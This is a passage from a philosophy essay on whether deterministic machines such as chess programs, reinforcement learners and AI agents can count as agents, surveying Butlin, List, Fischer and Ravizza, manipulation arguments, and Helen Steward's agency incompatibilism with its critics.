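Another way to rule out thermostats as agents is to look at how a system came to behave as it does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought and requires learning. For example, a bird pecks at a red pellet and finds it tasty. Because some state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state, and its pecking is then an action. Dennett asked why evolution or a designer couldn't play the same role as learning. Butlin concedes that there is more to say about this, but points out that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

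Butlin objects that Dretske's theory is still too permissive. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each picture, its training procedure supplied the correct label and adjusted the network to make that label more likely. A pattern of activity correlated with pandas came to cause the answer "panda", as Dretske requires. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing any goal. Its answers don't affect which picture comes next, so it could never learn to give one answer because of what that answer would lead to.

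Reinforcement learning is different in exactly this respect. The system receives a state of its environment, produces an output, and gets back a numerical reward along with a new state, which depends partly on what it just did. It has to learn which outputs bring the most reward over a whole episode. In one method, Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves this estimate in the direction of the error

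R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for opening a cupboard, but must first fetch a key, which brings no reward. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. On the first run, fetching the key brings no reward and its estimate stays at 0. Opening the cupboard then has an error of 10, so its estimate rises to 5. On the second run, fetching the key has an error of 0 + (0.9 × 5) − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The robot now values fetching the key, although it has never been rewarded for that. With enough runs, the estimate will approach 9, and the robot will fetch the key rather than take an action that brings an immediate reward of 1.

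Butlin thinks an agent must produce outputs because it has learned, through a process sensitive to their consequences, that they contribute to doing well over an episode. If a robot has learned in this way to fetch a key in order to open a cupboard, "in order to" describes the actual causes of its behaviour. A deterministic machine can do all of this.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) concludes that systems that learn a model of their environment and search forward through it have a form of agency that we may reasonably call acting for reasons, whereas simpler reinforcement learners meet only the conditions for minimal agency. R-Max, for example, keeps one table of what follows each action and another of the reward in each state. It calculates a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the action that begins the best sequence. Its reason for acting can consist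 of a prediction, which plays the part of Larry's belief about the barber, and an expected reward, which plays the part of his wish for a haircut.

Butlin's account makes agency depend on a system's history, which has some surprising consequences. A system that engineers have trained and then frozen, so that it can no longer learn, is still an agent, because learning still explains its outputs. A second system that learned by supervised training to copy the first one's every move is not an agent. A program that plans using a model its programmer supplied is not an agent either, however well it plans, so the plain chess program is excluded. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. That is hard to believe, because the replica would duck if we threw a stone at it, and for the same reasons as anyone else. Learning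 explains well how a machine can come to have goals that nobody wrote into it, but it is less convincing as a requirement for having goals at all.

Butlin denied in 2022 that basic language models are agents, because they learn to predict the next word of existing text and their predictions don't affect what they read next. The agents of 2026 differ from these models if their makers have trained them further by reinforcement learning on whole tasks. A coding agent gets no reward just for running the tests early. If it has learned to run them early because the results make the later steps go better, it is doing what the robot does with the key.

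### Which state makes the difference?

A goal could sit inside a machine and do nothing, so an agent's goals and beliefs must also control its behaviour. List takes his account of control from joint work with Peter Menzies. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two things are true:

1. Without that state, the person would not have acted in that way.
2. With it, the person would act in that way even if the circumstances were slightly different.

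His example is a vote in a committee. He wouldn't raise his arm without the intention to vote yes, and with that intention he would also raise it in similar circumstances. His exact brain state wasn't necessary, because his arm would still have gone up if one neuron had fired a moment later. The intention is therefore a better candidate for the cause than the brain state that realises it.

With a deterministic machine, we can check both conditions by experiment, because we can restore it to an earlier state and run it again, which we can't do with a committee member. Suppose the chess program gives up a rook to win a queen. The programmer restores the position, edits the scoring function so that a queen is worth less than a rook, and runs the program again. This time it declines the exchange. She then restores the original values and moves an irrelevant pawn, and the program makes the exchange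 again. The program's choice therefore depends on how it values the pieces.

This kind of control is compatible with having options, because the options are open before the agent forms an intention. An option is something that the agent's state leaves open, and while a woman is deciding what to drink, her beliefs and desires leave both tea and coffee possible. Once she has formed an intention, what she drinks varies with it. The intention couldn't control whether she drinks tea if it might just as easily lead to coffee.

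Difference-making is common. The dial on a thermostat meets both conditions, because turning it reliably changes when the heating comes on, in all sorts of weather. List also requires the system to be an intentional agent, so the example is no objection to his view. But the control he describes adds little to the case that a machine is an agent unless the machine already has goals.

### Responding to reasons

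John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require more in their account of the control needed for moral responsibility. Fischer distinguishes this control from free will. They look at the process that actually leads to an action, such as ordinary deliberation or an overpowering urge, and ask how it would respond if the reasons were different. An ordinary shoplifter would put a bottle back if a guard were watching, but a man with a strong enough compulsion might see the guard, understand what would happen, and take it anyway. Fischer and Ravizza require the process to be reasons-responsive, meaning that it recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern and would lead the person to act differently for at least some of them.

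A deterministic machine can have goals and control, because whether it has them depends on what the same process would do in other circumstances. A thermostat responds only to temperature, and not, for example, to whether anyone is home. A chess program responds to everything that bears on winning, but it would keep playing if the building were on fire.

*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) applied the idea to a language model. Porter set the model's temperature to zero, so that it should always give the same output for the same prompt, and treated it as a deterministic system. Porter then gave it moral dilemmas and introduced complications such as personal relationships and social pressure. The model adjusted its choices in response to new information and to inconsistencies in its reasoning, and Porter took this as support for a functional kind of free will.

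The experiment shows that a deterministic system's moral verdicts can vary with the facts of a case. It is weaker evidence of reasons-responsiveness, which requires verdicts to vary with the right facts. You arguably have a reason to save your daughter before other people in danger. But disagreement from everyone else in the room may give you no reason to change your verdict, and a model that changes its verdict in response may simply be yielding to social pressure. A stricter experiment would also vary details that should not affect the verdict, such as the colour of somebody's coat.

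### A machine that changes its own goals

So far the machine has pursued goals but has not chosen any. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) distinguish four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating new goals, and "agent determinism", in which the agent itself initiates its acts under its own laws. They think the intentional stance is the wrong tool for explaining this, because it predicts what a system does without identifying the mechanism that makes it act.

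They also object to tests like the programmer's. She can't edit the scoring function without also changing the physical state of the memory that stores it, so her experiment doesn't isolate the higher-level state as a cause. Their algebra makes the worry precise. Let x be the system's low-level state, let v be everything else that matters at that level, and let X be a high-level state that x fixes, so that X = b(x). Suppose X appears to influence what happens next:

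(x′, v′) = p(x, v, X).

Since X is b(x), we can write p(x, v, b(x)) instead, and X disappears from the equation. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X has no causal power of its own. This standard is severe, because by the same reasoning the pressure in a boiler never makes it burst, since the motions of the molecules fix the pressure. Someone who accepts List's two conditions will say that the pressure makes the difference and that nothing more is needed for it to be a cause.

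Their own model has two laws. The higher level contains a code, c, which specifies an equation that the system is to satisfy. A feedback error, ε(c), measures how far the system is from satisfying it for a given input, d. In simplified notation:

(x′, v′, d′) = p(x, v, ε(c)(d))

(c′, w′) = P(c, w)

The lower law, p, adjusts the physical state to reduce the error, and the system settles when the error reaches zero. The upper law, P, rewrites the code, and w stands for anything else P depends on. When P changes the equation, there is a new error to reduce and the system moves again. Ohmura and colleagues identify P with the "I" that begins an action. Because x does not determine c, the substitution that eliminated X won't eliminate c.

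The model offers a definite mechanism for replacing one goal with another from inside, which thermostats lack. Both laws are functions, so x, v, d, c and w together still form a deterministic machine in the ordinary sense. Whether the upper level is "independent" also depends on what we count as part of the low-level state. A physical machine has to store c somewhere, and if we count that part of its memory in the low-level state, the upper law has nothing left to govern independently.

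A heating controller seems to fit the equations if it keeps the study as warm as the kitchen until noon and then, following a timetable, as warm as the bedroom. The molecules in each room fix its temperature, the controller reduces the difference between two temperatures, and the timetable changes which two it compares. Nobody would call the timetable an "I", because P, as written, receives nothing from the lower level, so the goals change regardless of what the system perceives. Ohmura and colleagues say that the "I" draws on experience, but the equations don't yet show how, and they admit that it is not fully clear how a system would arrive at meaningful goals. A law that generated goals in response to reasons would be far closer to what people do when they change their minds about what to pursue.

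### Whose purposes are they?

Someone may accept that a machine has goals that control it, yet deny that those goals are its own. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon discusses Deborah Johnson's version of this objection, which holds that the intentions of designers and users wholly determine whatever purposes a machine has. For example, a search engine looks for pages because people built it to do so and someone typed in a query. Johnson allows that machines can be autonomous in the engineering sense of working without a person directing each step, but she reserves for humans the moral sense, in which someone freely chooses how to act.

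Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes this as a contrast between original and derived agency, and examines Lynne Rudder Baker's 1981 argument that machines can't have original agency. Baker argued that intending to do something requires endorsing the thought "I shall do it", which takes a first-person perspective. Third-person information can't supply that perspective. For example, Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is talking about himself. According to Baker, a machine has only third-person information, which it transforms according to rules.

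Berkich thinks that Baker's requirement is too strong even for people. In one example, a caveman named Thog climbs a tree to escape a sabre-toothed tiger. If he had to stop and think "I shall climb this tree", he would probably be eaten. On Davidson's account, Thog needs only a wish to escape and a belief that climbing will let him do so, as long as the wish and belief cause the climbing in the right way. Baker herself later credited dogs with a rudimentary first-person perspective that requires no concept of oneself.

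Berkich also rejects the argument's picture of programming, in which a machine is like a clockwork toy car that follows a route notched into a plastic disk and goes only where the disk's maker decided. Many machines determine their own course of action. They take in information their programmers never had, learn by trial and error, or run code that emerged from rounds of random mutation and selection. Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, and the rovers mapped the ground and chose the routes. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", which seems right.

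But learning doesn't completely free a machine from its designers, because someone has to decide what counts as success. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, considers a learner whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. It may choose grapes by accident or through ignorance, but not knowingly and competently. It also can't learn a different reward function, because the one it has guides its learning. A larger environment doesn't change this, and randomness only makes the agent less predictable. A second system that learns which reward function to adopt needs a higher reward function of its own, which someone also has to specify. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is not morally responsible for the bad things it does, and adds that the same is true of people if they are reinforcement learners with biology as the designer.

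This argument is against responsibility, not agency, and it doesn't depend on determinism. A compatibilist can resist it even as an argument about responsibility. The cheese-lover's inability to choose grapes is like Luther's inability to recant, since both come from what the agent cares about most. We don't usually excuse a cruel man on the grounds that he would have had to care about something else to be kind.

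### Manipulated people and designed machines

Incompatibilists have turned the worry about designers into an argument against compatibilism in general. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, concerns a man who commits a murder. In each case he meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed for freedom and responsibility. It runs roughly as follows:

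1. Manipulators stimulate the man's brain directly and so produce each of his decisions, including the decision to kill. He is not responsible for the murder.
2. If they had instead programmed him long before and left him to live an apparently normal life, there would be no relevant difference, so he would not be responsible.
3. If his upbringing had indoctrinated him to the same effect, there would again be no relevant difference, so he would not be responsible.
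4. The best explanation of these verdicts is that factors beyond his control determined what he did.
5. In a deterministic world, factors beyond his control also determine what a normally raised murderer does.
6. Therefore, if determinism is true, the normally raised murderer is not responsible either.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument removes the tampering. A goddess, Diana, lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out from the laws of nature which zygote (fertilised egg) will lead to it, assembles that zygote and never interferes again. It grows into Ernie, a thoughtful and self-controlled adult who, thirty years later, deliberates and brings about the event.

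1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. In a deterministic universe, there is no relevant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any other zygote does.
3. Therefore nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible for what they do.

For people these are thought experiments, but engineers do such things to machines every day.

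| Pereboom's case | What happens to the man | What happens to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Manipulators produce each decision as it comes | An operator sets each of its decisions by remote control |
| Programming | Manipulators fix his character in advance | A programmer writes its goals into the code |
| Indoctrination | His upbringing instils selfish values | A company trains it with rewards and corrections |
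| Ordinary life | Nobody designs him, but the past determines what he does | It evolves by mutation and selection, and nobody picks the result |

An engineer could even do what Diana does, using the computer on which two chess programs play each other with pseudo-random numbers to vary the games. She could try thousands of starting numbers, find one that leads to a queen sacrifice in game twelve, and sell the computer with that number built in. She knows that the sacrifice will happen because she has already watched it. When the buyer watches that game, the program still finds the move by searching, and it would still reject the move if the search had shown it to be a blunder.

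### Compatibilist replies

Frankfurt accepted the result. In his view, if a manipulator gives someone an entirely new character, that person is responsible for what he does with it. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and responsibility depends on how a person's mind is organised when he acts, not on whether someone planned those circumstances. The same reasoning would make a machine's goals its own if they played the right part in how it works, whoever put them there. This view is consistent, but it implies that a man is to blame for a murder even if scientists wired him to want to commit it.

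Other compatibilists say that responsibility also depends on the agent's past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares responsibility on such views to a sunburn, because an identical-looking burn is not a sunburn unless the sun caused it. Gary Watson's discussion of Robert Alton Harris, who murdered two boys, gives this some support. Newspaper readers who learned how callously Harris behaved, and then about the abuse and cruelty he had grown up with, might well feel less certain about blaming him. Fischer and Ravizza require that the process behind an action be the agent's own, which depends on how the agent acquired it and came to accept it as his. Such a requirement would favour machines that learned their goals over machines given their goals by programmers, much as Butlin's account of agency does. But it doesn't help with Ernie, who grew up and learned like anyone else, or with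 Pereboom's programmers, who could write a suitable history into their program.

We can also distinguish designing something from controlling it. A controller watches what the thing does and corrects it when it strays, as a pilot does with a drone. The manipulators who produce each of the man's decisions have this kind of control, so perhaps they are acting through him and he isn't acting at all. Diana gave up this control over Ernie thirty years ago. An incompatibilist will reply that she gave it up only because she didn't need it, and that perfect foresight leaves Ernie no freer than constant supervision would. This reply is strong in Ernie's case but weaker for most actual machines, because their designers can't foresee what the machines will encounter. Engineers let the Mars rovers choose their own routes because nobody on Earth could steer them around each rock in time.

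Sven Nyholm argues that we should see machine agency as a collaboration in which people initiate and supervise what the machine does. Christian List answers that a system that waits for instructions may still be an agent while carrying them out, much as a hibernating animal is an agent whose agency is dormant. He imagines a drone that guards a coastline for long periods and deals with threats that nobody specified in advance. Its operators chose the task, but it would be misleading to credit them with each of its actions.

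A final argument dispenses with manipulators. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Fisher's Argument* sets out a reply to Margaret Boden and Aaron Sloman, who thought that progress in AI would show how free action is possible in a world that science can explain. Fisher thought it could do nothing of the kind:

1. If a machine can act freely, then a human can act freely.
2. If determinism is true, no human can act freely.
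3. Determinism is true.
4. Therefore no machine can act freely.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't depend on anything about machines. Compatibilists reject the second premise, and whether the third is true is an open question in physics. If the third is false, the argument doesn't apply to a deterministic machine in an indeterministic world. Fisher was right that a computer that plans and pursues purposes won't by itself refute an incompatibilist about free will, but he conceded that computers may well come to do these things. Likewise, Pereboom's murderer kills someone, and Ernie does what Diana wanted. These arguments start from the assumption that all of them act, and conclude that none of them acts freely.

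## Whether action itself requires indeterminism

Helen Steward holds that if Ernie and Pereboom's murderer live in a deterministic world, neither of them acts at all. She calls this view agency incompatibilism and applies it to cats as well as people. If she is right, no amount of planning, learning or sensitivity to reasons could make a deterministic machine an agent.

Incompatibilists usually worry that it is unfair to blame someone for something she couldn't have avoided. Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, argues instead that only an agent can be responsible for anything, so if determinism rules out agents, it also rules out responsibility.

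Steward rejects the causal theory of action because much of what people do, such as pacing aimlessly, jiggling their feet or fiddling with their jewellery, seems not to be prompted by beliefs and desires. She also thinks the theory leaves out the agent. However firmly a man intends to get out of bed, he may still lie there. According to Steward, we ordinarily think that nothing before an action makes it inevitable.

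### The settling argument

Steward's fullest case is in her 2012 book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*. Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, reconstructs its main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Whenever an agent acts, some matter is up to her at that time.
2. If a matter is up to her when she acts, she settles it then.
3. Nobody can settle at a time a matter that is already settled.
4. If determinism is true, every matter has been settled since the beginning of time.
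5. Therefore, if determinism is true, nobody ever acts.

The matters in question include whether a woman will raise her arm at noon. Steward thinks of this as a question that could go either way until something happens to close it. Clarke offers a more exact version. The woman's action at noon settles whether p if it meets two conditions:

- given the laws of nature, the action guarantees that p or guarantees that not-p, and
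- given the laws of nature, nothing before noon guarantees either.

In a deterministic world the second condition always fails, because the state of the world a million years ago already guaranteed that her arm would go up.

Things other than agents can also settle what happens. If an unstable atom emits a particle and nothing earlier guaranteed that it would, the emission settles whether the atom emits a particle at that moment, even though the atom does not act. Settling is therefore meant to be necessary for action but not sufficient.

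Steward also runs the argument in the other direction. Eagle's *AJP Book Note* sets out her reasoning that some animals move themselves, that this requires an open future, and that determinism is therefore false. This is a strong conclusion to draw from the existence of such animals, and most of her critics ask whether the second and third steps use "settle" in the same sense.

### The cat that can't help stalking

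Steward describes the ability to act as a two-way power, one that its owner can use or not use at the time. A sugar lump's power to dissolve is one-way, since the sugar must dissolve once it is in enough warm water. For a two-way power, the right circumstances are necessary for its use but never sufficient. Steward (2013), in *Responses*, adds that leaving such a power unused is not a way of using it. Her example is that she had not sung for the past hour, but had not been exercising a power of not singing.

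Steward requires that an action have at least one description under which the agent could have refrained from it. Instinctive behavior can meet this requirement. Stalking is a clear example of animal action, yet Steward accepts that a bored cat that has just spotted a mouse in the grass may be unable to refrain from it. The cat can still go left or right of a bush, creep more or less slowly, and crouch in one place or another. It could therefore have refrained from stalking the mouse by that route and at that speed, even if it couldn't have refrained from stalking it altogether.

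People, like the cat, sometimes can't help doing something but could do it in different ways. A mother whose children are trapped in a burning house may be unable to keep from running in, but she could use the back door and search upstairs first. A heroin addict who can't resist injecting might still use either arm.

Steward uses the same idea to answer a famous kind of example from Harry Frankfurt. In one version, Gunnar plans to shoot Ridley. Cosser, who also wants Ridley dead, has secretly put a device in Gunnar's brain that will give him an irresistible desire to shoot if he wavers. Gunnar doesn't waver, and the device stays off. He seems fully responsible, although he could not have avoided shooting Ridley. Steward replies that if the device had come on, the shooting would not have been Gunnar's action, because Cosser would have settled that it happened. On her view, Gunnar therefore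 did have an alternative, which was not to perform the action of shooting. A causal theorist will say that Gunnar would still have acted, because his own desire would have moved his finger.

John Martin Fischer and Derk Pereboom object that if the mother deserves praise, it is hardly because she had an alternative as slight as going in through the back door. Steward agrees, but she thinks such alternatives matter because without them nobody would be acting, and so there would be nobody to praise.

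This requirement is modest, so it is easy to believe that animals meet it. It is harder to see why undetermined details should make a movement the cat's own. A gymnast trains for years to remove variation from her vault. If she succeeded completely, so that her intention and the state of the equipment fixed every movement, most people would say that she had gained control over her body, but Steward has to say that the gymnast had stopped acting.

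Steward also has trouble with movements that nobody thinks about. She wants to count absent-minded foot-tapping as action and exclude the tremor of Parkinson's disease. In her book, the test for action was whether the agent could bring the movement under deliberate control at a moment's notice. Christos Douskos pointed out that breathing passes this test, although it isn't normally an action. Steward conceded the point and suggested that the difference is whether the movement is already being controlled. For example, a woman who fiddles with her necklace without noticing still doesn't grasp at random. *Agential Settling Requires a Conscious Intention* (2015) argues that unconscious fiddling doesn't settle anything. Either way, this ongoing control is Frankfurt's guidance, which a deterministic machine can have.

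### What follows for machines

Steward accepts that objects can cause things in a deterministic world, as when a car demolishes a wall. In *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, Steward (2014) calls such objects "movers" and says that a deterministic world could contain plenty of them, but no agents. The chess program and the thermostat would be movers at best.

Steward (2022) comes closest to discussing robots in *Animal Agency*, when she considers the paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims using tiny hairs. Its direction seems to depend on a few factors, such as the temperature and acidity of the water. She suggests that if these turn out to fix its movements almost entirely, it may belong with robots and self-driving cars. Its biological program and its environment would together settle where it goes, leaving nothing for the creature to settle. A cow wandering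 across a field seems different to her, because even with everything beforehand held fixed, it need not have moved in exactly that way at exactly that time.

This reasoning also applies to a deterministic machine in an indeterministic world. Suppose that nothing in the past guaranteed which move a chess player would make against a deterministic program. The program's reply is unsettled until she moves. Her move and the program's state then guarantee the reply before the program begins to search. The reply is therefore settled several seconds before the program plays it, and the player does more to settle it than the program does.

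But nobody can observe the difference between the cow and the program. A robot cat with good sensors would also go left round the bush one day and right another, as the light and the mouse's position varied. We could show that the robot was deterministic by restoring it and the whole garden to an earlier state, but we can't do that with a real cat. So the variety in a cat's behaviour is no evidence that it has a two-way power rather than a very complicated one-way power.

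Steward also excludes computers for a reason unrelated to determinism. The causal theory defines action in terms of bodily movements, and Steward points out that we don't think of everything that moves as having a body. She writes that "No clock or computer or mobile phone 'has' a body". An animal owns and directs its body, whereas a clock simply is a physical object. She knows of no agents except animals and doubts that the idea of any other kind makes sense.

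This is nearly circular as an argument against machine agency. Steward thinks that having a body, in this sense, may be the same thing as being an agent, so anyone who believes that a robot acts will also believe that it has a body. Her remark about clocks and phones matches the way people talk, but it is less obviously true of a four-legged robot that stumbles on ice and recovers its footing, since it is natural to say that the robot moved its legs.

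### Two ways of settling a question

Clarke's objection is that step 2 is plausible in one sense of "settle", while steps 3 and 4 are true together only in another.

Steward allowed that "settle" has a weaker sense. If four dominoes stand in a row and someone knocks over the first, the fall of the third may settle whether the fourth will fall, even though the first push had already determined it. But she replied that nothing can settle a matter *at a time* if it was already settled earlier, and that her argument depends on this stronger sense.

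Clarke answers with an example. He wants to find out whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in assassinating President Kennedy, so he reads a good deal, talks to people who know about it, and makes up his mind. At that moment he settles whether he believes that Oswald acted alone. The matter was not already settled in that way, because he had not yet made up his mind. This is consistent with its having been settled in another way if determinism is true, because conditions at the beginning of the world would then have guaranteed what he would come to believe.

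Before the chess program searches, its state and the position guarantee the knight move, so in one sense the move is already settled. In a second sense, the search settles it, by comparing the knight move with the bishop move and selecting one. Compatibilists can accept step 2 if "settle" means something like the second sense, but then step 3 is false when the move was settled earlier only in the first sense. If "settle" has Steward's sense throughout, steps 3 and 4 are true, and compatibilists will ask why they should accept step 2.

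Saying that something is "up to" someone doesn't help decide between these senses. When a graduate student asks Clarke whether she may arrange her courses in a certain way, and the rules neither require nor forbid it, he tells her that it's up to her. He would naturally be understood as telling her what the rules allow, not as making a claim about physics.

Neil Levy defends a similar position about belief in *Believing in compatibilism*. He argues that forming and revising beliefs can be part of a person's agency if the mechanisms involved respond properly to reasons. He sees no need for indeterminism, and he denies that evidence forces a belief on someone whose mind responds to it mechanistically.

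Steward conceded to Clarke that adding "at a time" does not isolate the sense she needs, since "settle at a time" has all the ambiguities of "settle". She also agreed that she had been too quick to assume that every compatibilist relies on the causal theory of action. The second concession matters because her book argues for indeterminism largely by attacking that theory. In *Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (2013), for example, Karin Boxer accepts Steward's case against the causal theory but still thinks that an agent who is more than a bundle of mental states could exist in a deterministic world.

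### Rufus takes the bus

Sean Clancy tried to say what settling would be for a compatibilist. *A strong compatibilist account of settling* (2013) is his attempt to improve on the weak account that Steward had sketched and dismissed. According to Steward, he proposed that a question is unsettled if and only if its answer would vary with some agent's mental states. She objected that whether a radioactive atom will emit a particle may be unsettled although it depends on nobody's mind. She then repaired the account on his behalf. An agent settles at time t whether p if and only if:

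1. whether p depends on her mental states at t, so that if they had been different, the answer might have been different;
2. it does not depend on anyone's mental states after t; and
3. nothing leaves the answer open after t.

If determinism is true, the third condition holds automatically. A deterministic machine could settle things in this sense, provided it has mental states. If we count a chess program's valuation of the pieces as a mental state, then the program settles its move as the search ends. A programmer can change the move by editing the valuation during the search, but not after the program has sent the move.

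Clancy's own example is Rufus, who lives in a deterministic universe and is deciding whether to take the bus. He wants to save money on petrol, but he doesn't like riding with other people. He takes the bus, but he would not have done so if his attitudes had been different. Clancy insists that Rufus himself produces the action, not his attitudes. Clancy means the example to show that a compatibilist can talk about settling without accepting the causal theory.

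Steward doubts that the example is coherent. If Rufus's attitudes and other internal conditions determine that he will board the bus, she can't see what is left for Rufus to do. A compatibilist will answer that Rufus doesn't have to do anything extra. When his wish to save money outweighs his dislike of crowds and his legs carry him onto the bus, that is Rufus settling the matter. Steward admits that this reply leaves the original disagreement unresolved.

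Kim Frost suggested another compatibilist position, which he traces to Aristotle. A doctor's skill is a two-way power, because having the skill, a patient and the right instruments does not guarantee that she will treat anyone. Her desire determines whether she does. Steward asks why desire isn't just one more condition. Suppose a doctor has attacks of anxiety that stop him working. If the absence of anxiety is a condition of using his skill, it is hard to say why the presence of a desire is not one too. Once every condition is counted, the power looks one-way. Steward thinks desire is special only because we ascribe it afterwards. We see that someone has done something, find no sign of compulsion or accident, and conclude that she wanted to. This fits the woman fiddling with her necklace quite well, but not someone who says at breakfast that she wants to see a film and buys a ticket that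 evening.

### Do the neurons leave anything for the animal to do?

Steward's worry about Rufus has a more general form. If the state of a cat's neurons at each moment guarantees their state at the next, the neurons seem to do all the causing, leaving nothing for the cat to cause. Steward concludes that the neurons' state at one moment does not guarantee their state at the next.

Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, replies that this runs together two ideas:

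- Lawful sufficiency: the earlier low-level state and the laws guarantee what happens next.
- Causal completeness: the low-level description mentions every cause of what happens next.

Even if the state of Jane's neurons guaranteed that she would take a beer from the fridge, that does not obviously rule out her desire for a beer as also being a cause. On List and Menzies's account, her desire would be the difference-making cause. Beebee adds that Steward already accepts something similar about cars. Steward says that a car demolished a wall even though the speed and mass of what hit the wall were enough to bring it down. Beebee asks why an agent and her neurons should be any different.

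Steward answers that being a cause isn't enough to make something an agent. Facts about a stone's mass can make a difference to whether a window breaks, but the stone isn't an agent. She is right, but Beebee's argument was only meant to show that determinism allows the agent to be a cause. Something else must distinguish Jane from the stone, and compatibilists can propose features such as goals and responsiveness to reasons. Steward proposes settling, so the appeal to neurons depends on the argument that Clarke had already challenged.

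Steward has a separate argument that whole animals influence their own parts. When she types a paragraph, the language areas of her brain must be working while eight fingers hit the right keys, her back keeps her upright and her eyes stay on the screen. An earlier state of her neurons might guarantee all this, but that state would be just as remarkable a combination, and Steward thinks that explaining one giant coincidence by another leaves the coincidence unexplained. She compares it with Aristotle's story of a man who goes to a well for a drink and meets the ruffians who kill him. We could explain why he was there and why they were there without explaining why they were there at the same time. Their meeting was bad luck and needs no further explanation, but the coordination involved in typing is not luck. She thinks it happens because the whole animal coordinates its parts.

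This is a good reason to look at more than single neurons, but it doesn't favour indeterminism. A robot that plays table tennis must coordinate its cameras, balance and arm just as finely, and a deterministic control program explains how it does so. Steward herself told Beebee that a whole may influence its parts even in a deterministic system, and that only the special influence involved in agency requires indeterminism, because agents must settle things.

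### What infants and children believe about agents

Each of these exchanges returns to the question of why we should think that agents settle things in Steward's strong sense. Her answer to Clarke was that this is an empirical question about how people think. She believes that everyone has the same deep concept of agency, including compatibilists who would deny it on reflection, and that psychologists can discover its structure. By her account, we think of an agent as something that

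- can move at least some parts of what we regard as its body,
- has some kind of subjective point of view,
- tries, wants and perceives, and
- settles certain matters about its own movements, so that what came before does not make them inevitable.

Only the last of these conflicts with determinism, so the evidence has to support that one in particular.

Steward cites a review by György Gergely and Gergely Csibra of how infants understand action. In their best-known experiment, twelve-month-olds watched a computer animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. Once the infants grew bored, the experimenters removed the barrier. In some trials the small circle then took a new, straight path to the large one, and in others it jumped as before, with nothing in the way. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, and these infants looked longer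 at the old jump. A comparison group, which had watched the same jump with the barrier out of the way from the start, showed no such preference. The first group seems to have understood the jump as a way of reaching the large circle, and to have expected the small circle to take the shortest route once it could.

In later experiments, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues found the same expectation at nine months but not at six. Infants showed it even when the small circle flew in from off the screen, with no sign that it had started its own movement.

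These impressive results about goals fit the proposal in *Animal Agency* (Steward 2009) that children have a basic concept of agency before they have full-blown concepts of belief and desire. But they offer no support for settling. The infants expected to be able to predict the circle's movements from its goal and the obstacles, as one would with a reliable mechanism for reaching goals. If anything, Steward's cat should make us expect the opposite result, since the leeway she insists on is leeway in the route. She can reply that an agent who is free to take a silly route usually won't, so the experiments don't count against her either.

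The "agents" were also only shapes on a screen, which is awkward for Steward. She regards it as a special case when we see one circle as trying to reach another, and thinks we then apply the concept of an agent only partially. That may be true of adults, who know that the circle is a drawing, but it is harder to say of infants, because their reactions to such circles are the evidence that they have the concept.

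*The Folk Psychology of Free Will*, a 2004 paper by Shaun Nichols, is much more relevant. In one experiment, young children watched an experimenter slide open the lid of a box and touch the bottom. They were then asked whether the experimenter had to do that or could have done something else. In a matching case, a ball sat on the lid and fell to the bottom when the lid slid open. Children tended to say that the experimenter could have done something else and that the ball could not.

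This shows that children distinguish between people and balls, but both answers are true in Taylor and Dennett's sense of "could", because in similar circumstances a hand sometimes does something else and a ball always falls. Steward needs the children to mean that the hand could have done something else in *identical* circumstances.

Nichols tried to test this as well. He told children about a girl who chose to steal candy and about a pot of water that boiled on a stove, and asked whether each event had to happen if everything in the world had been the same right up until then. They were more likely to say that the water had to boil than that the girl had to steal. This is the best evidence for Steward's view, but it is weak. Young children may not manage to hold everything fixed, including what is going on in the girl's head. Adults also ask "Did she have to?" when they want to know whether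 somebody made her do it. Water on a hot stove always boils, whereas children who want candy don't always steal it, so the cases differ in how much the outcome varies as well as in whether an agent is involved.

A better comparison would use something inanimate whose behaviour varies, such as a leaf blowing across a playground. If children said that the leaf didn't have to land where it did, their answers about the girl would not show that they think of agents differently. Asking them about a robot that chooses between two toys would be just as useful.

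Steward's view of this research is mixed. In 2012 she wrote that Nichols's evidence "strongly suggests" that we attribute two-way powers to agents, though she doubted his definition of agent causation, the idea that agents themselves cause things. Two years later, she told Clarke that she had found the evidence inadequate in her book, and that better experiments might soon appear. She also cites the long history of the free will problem, and how easily we make sense of weakness of will, as signs that our concept of agency conflicts with determinism. But people can also understand a man who stays in bed by supposing that his wish to sleep was stronger than his resolve to get up. The evidence so far supports a concept of agents as things that pursue goals, but doesn't settle whether indeterminism is part of that concept.

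### What if determinism turned out to be true?

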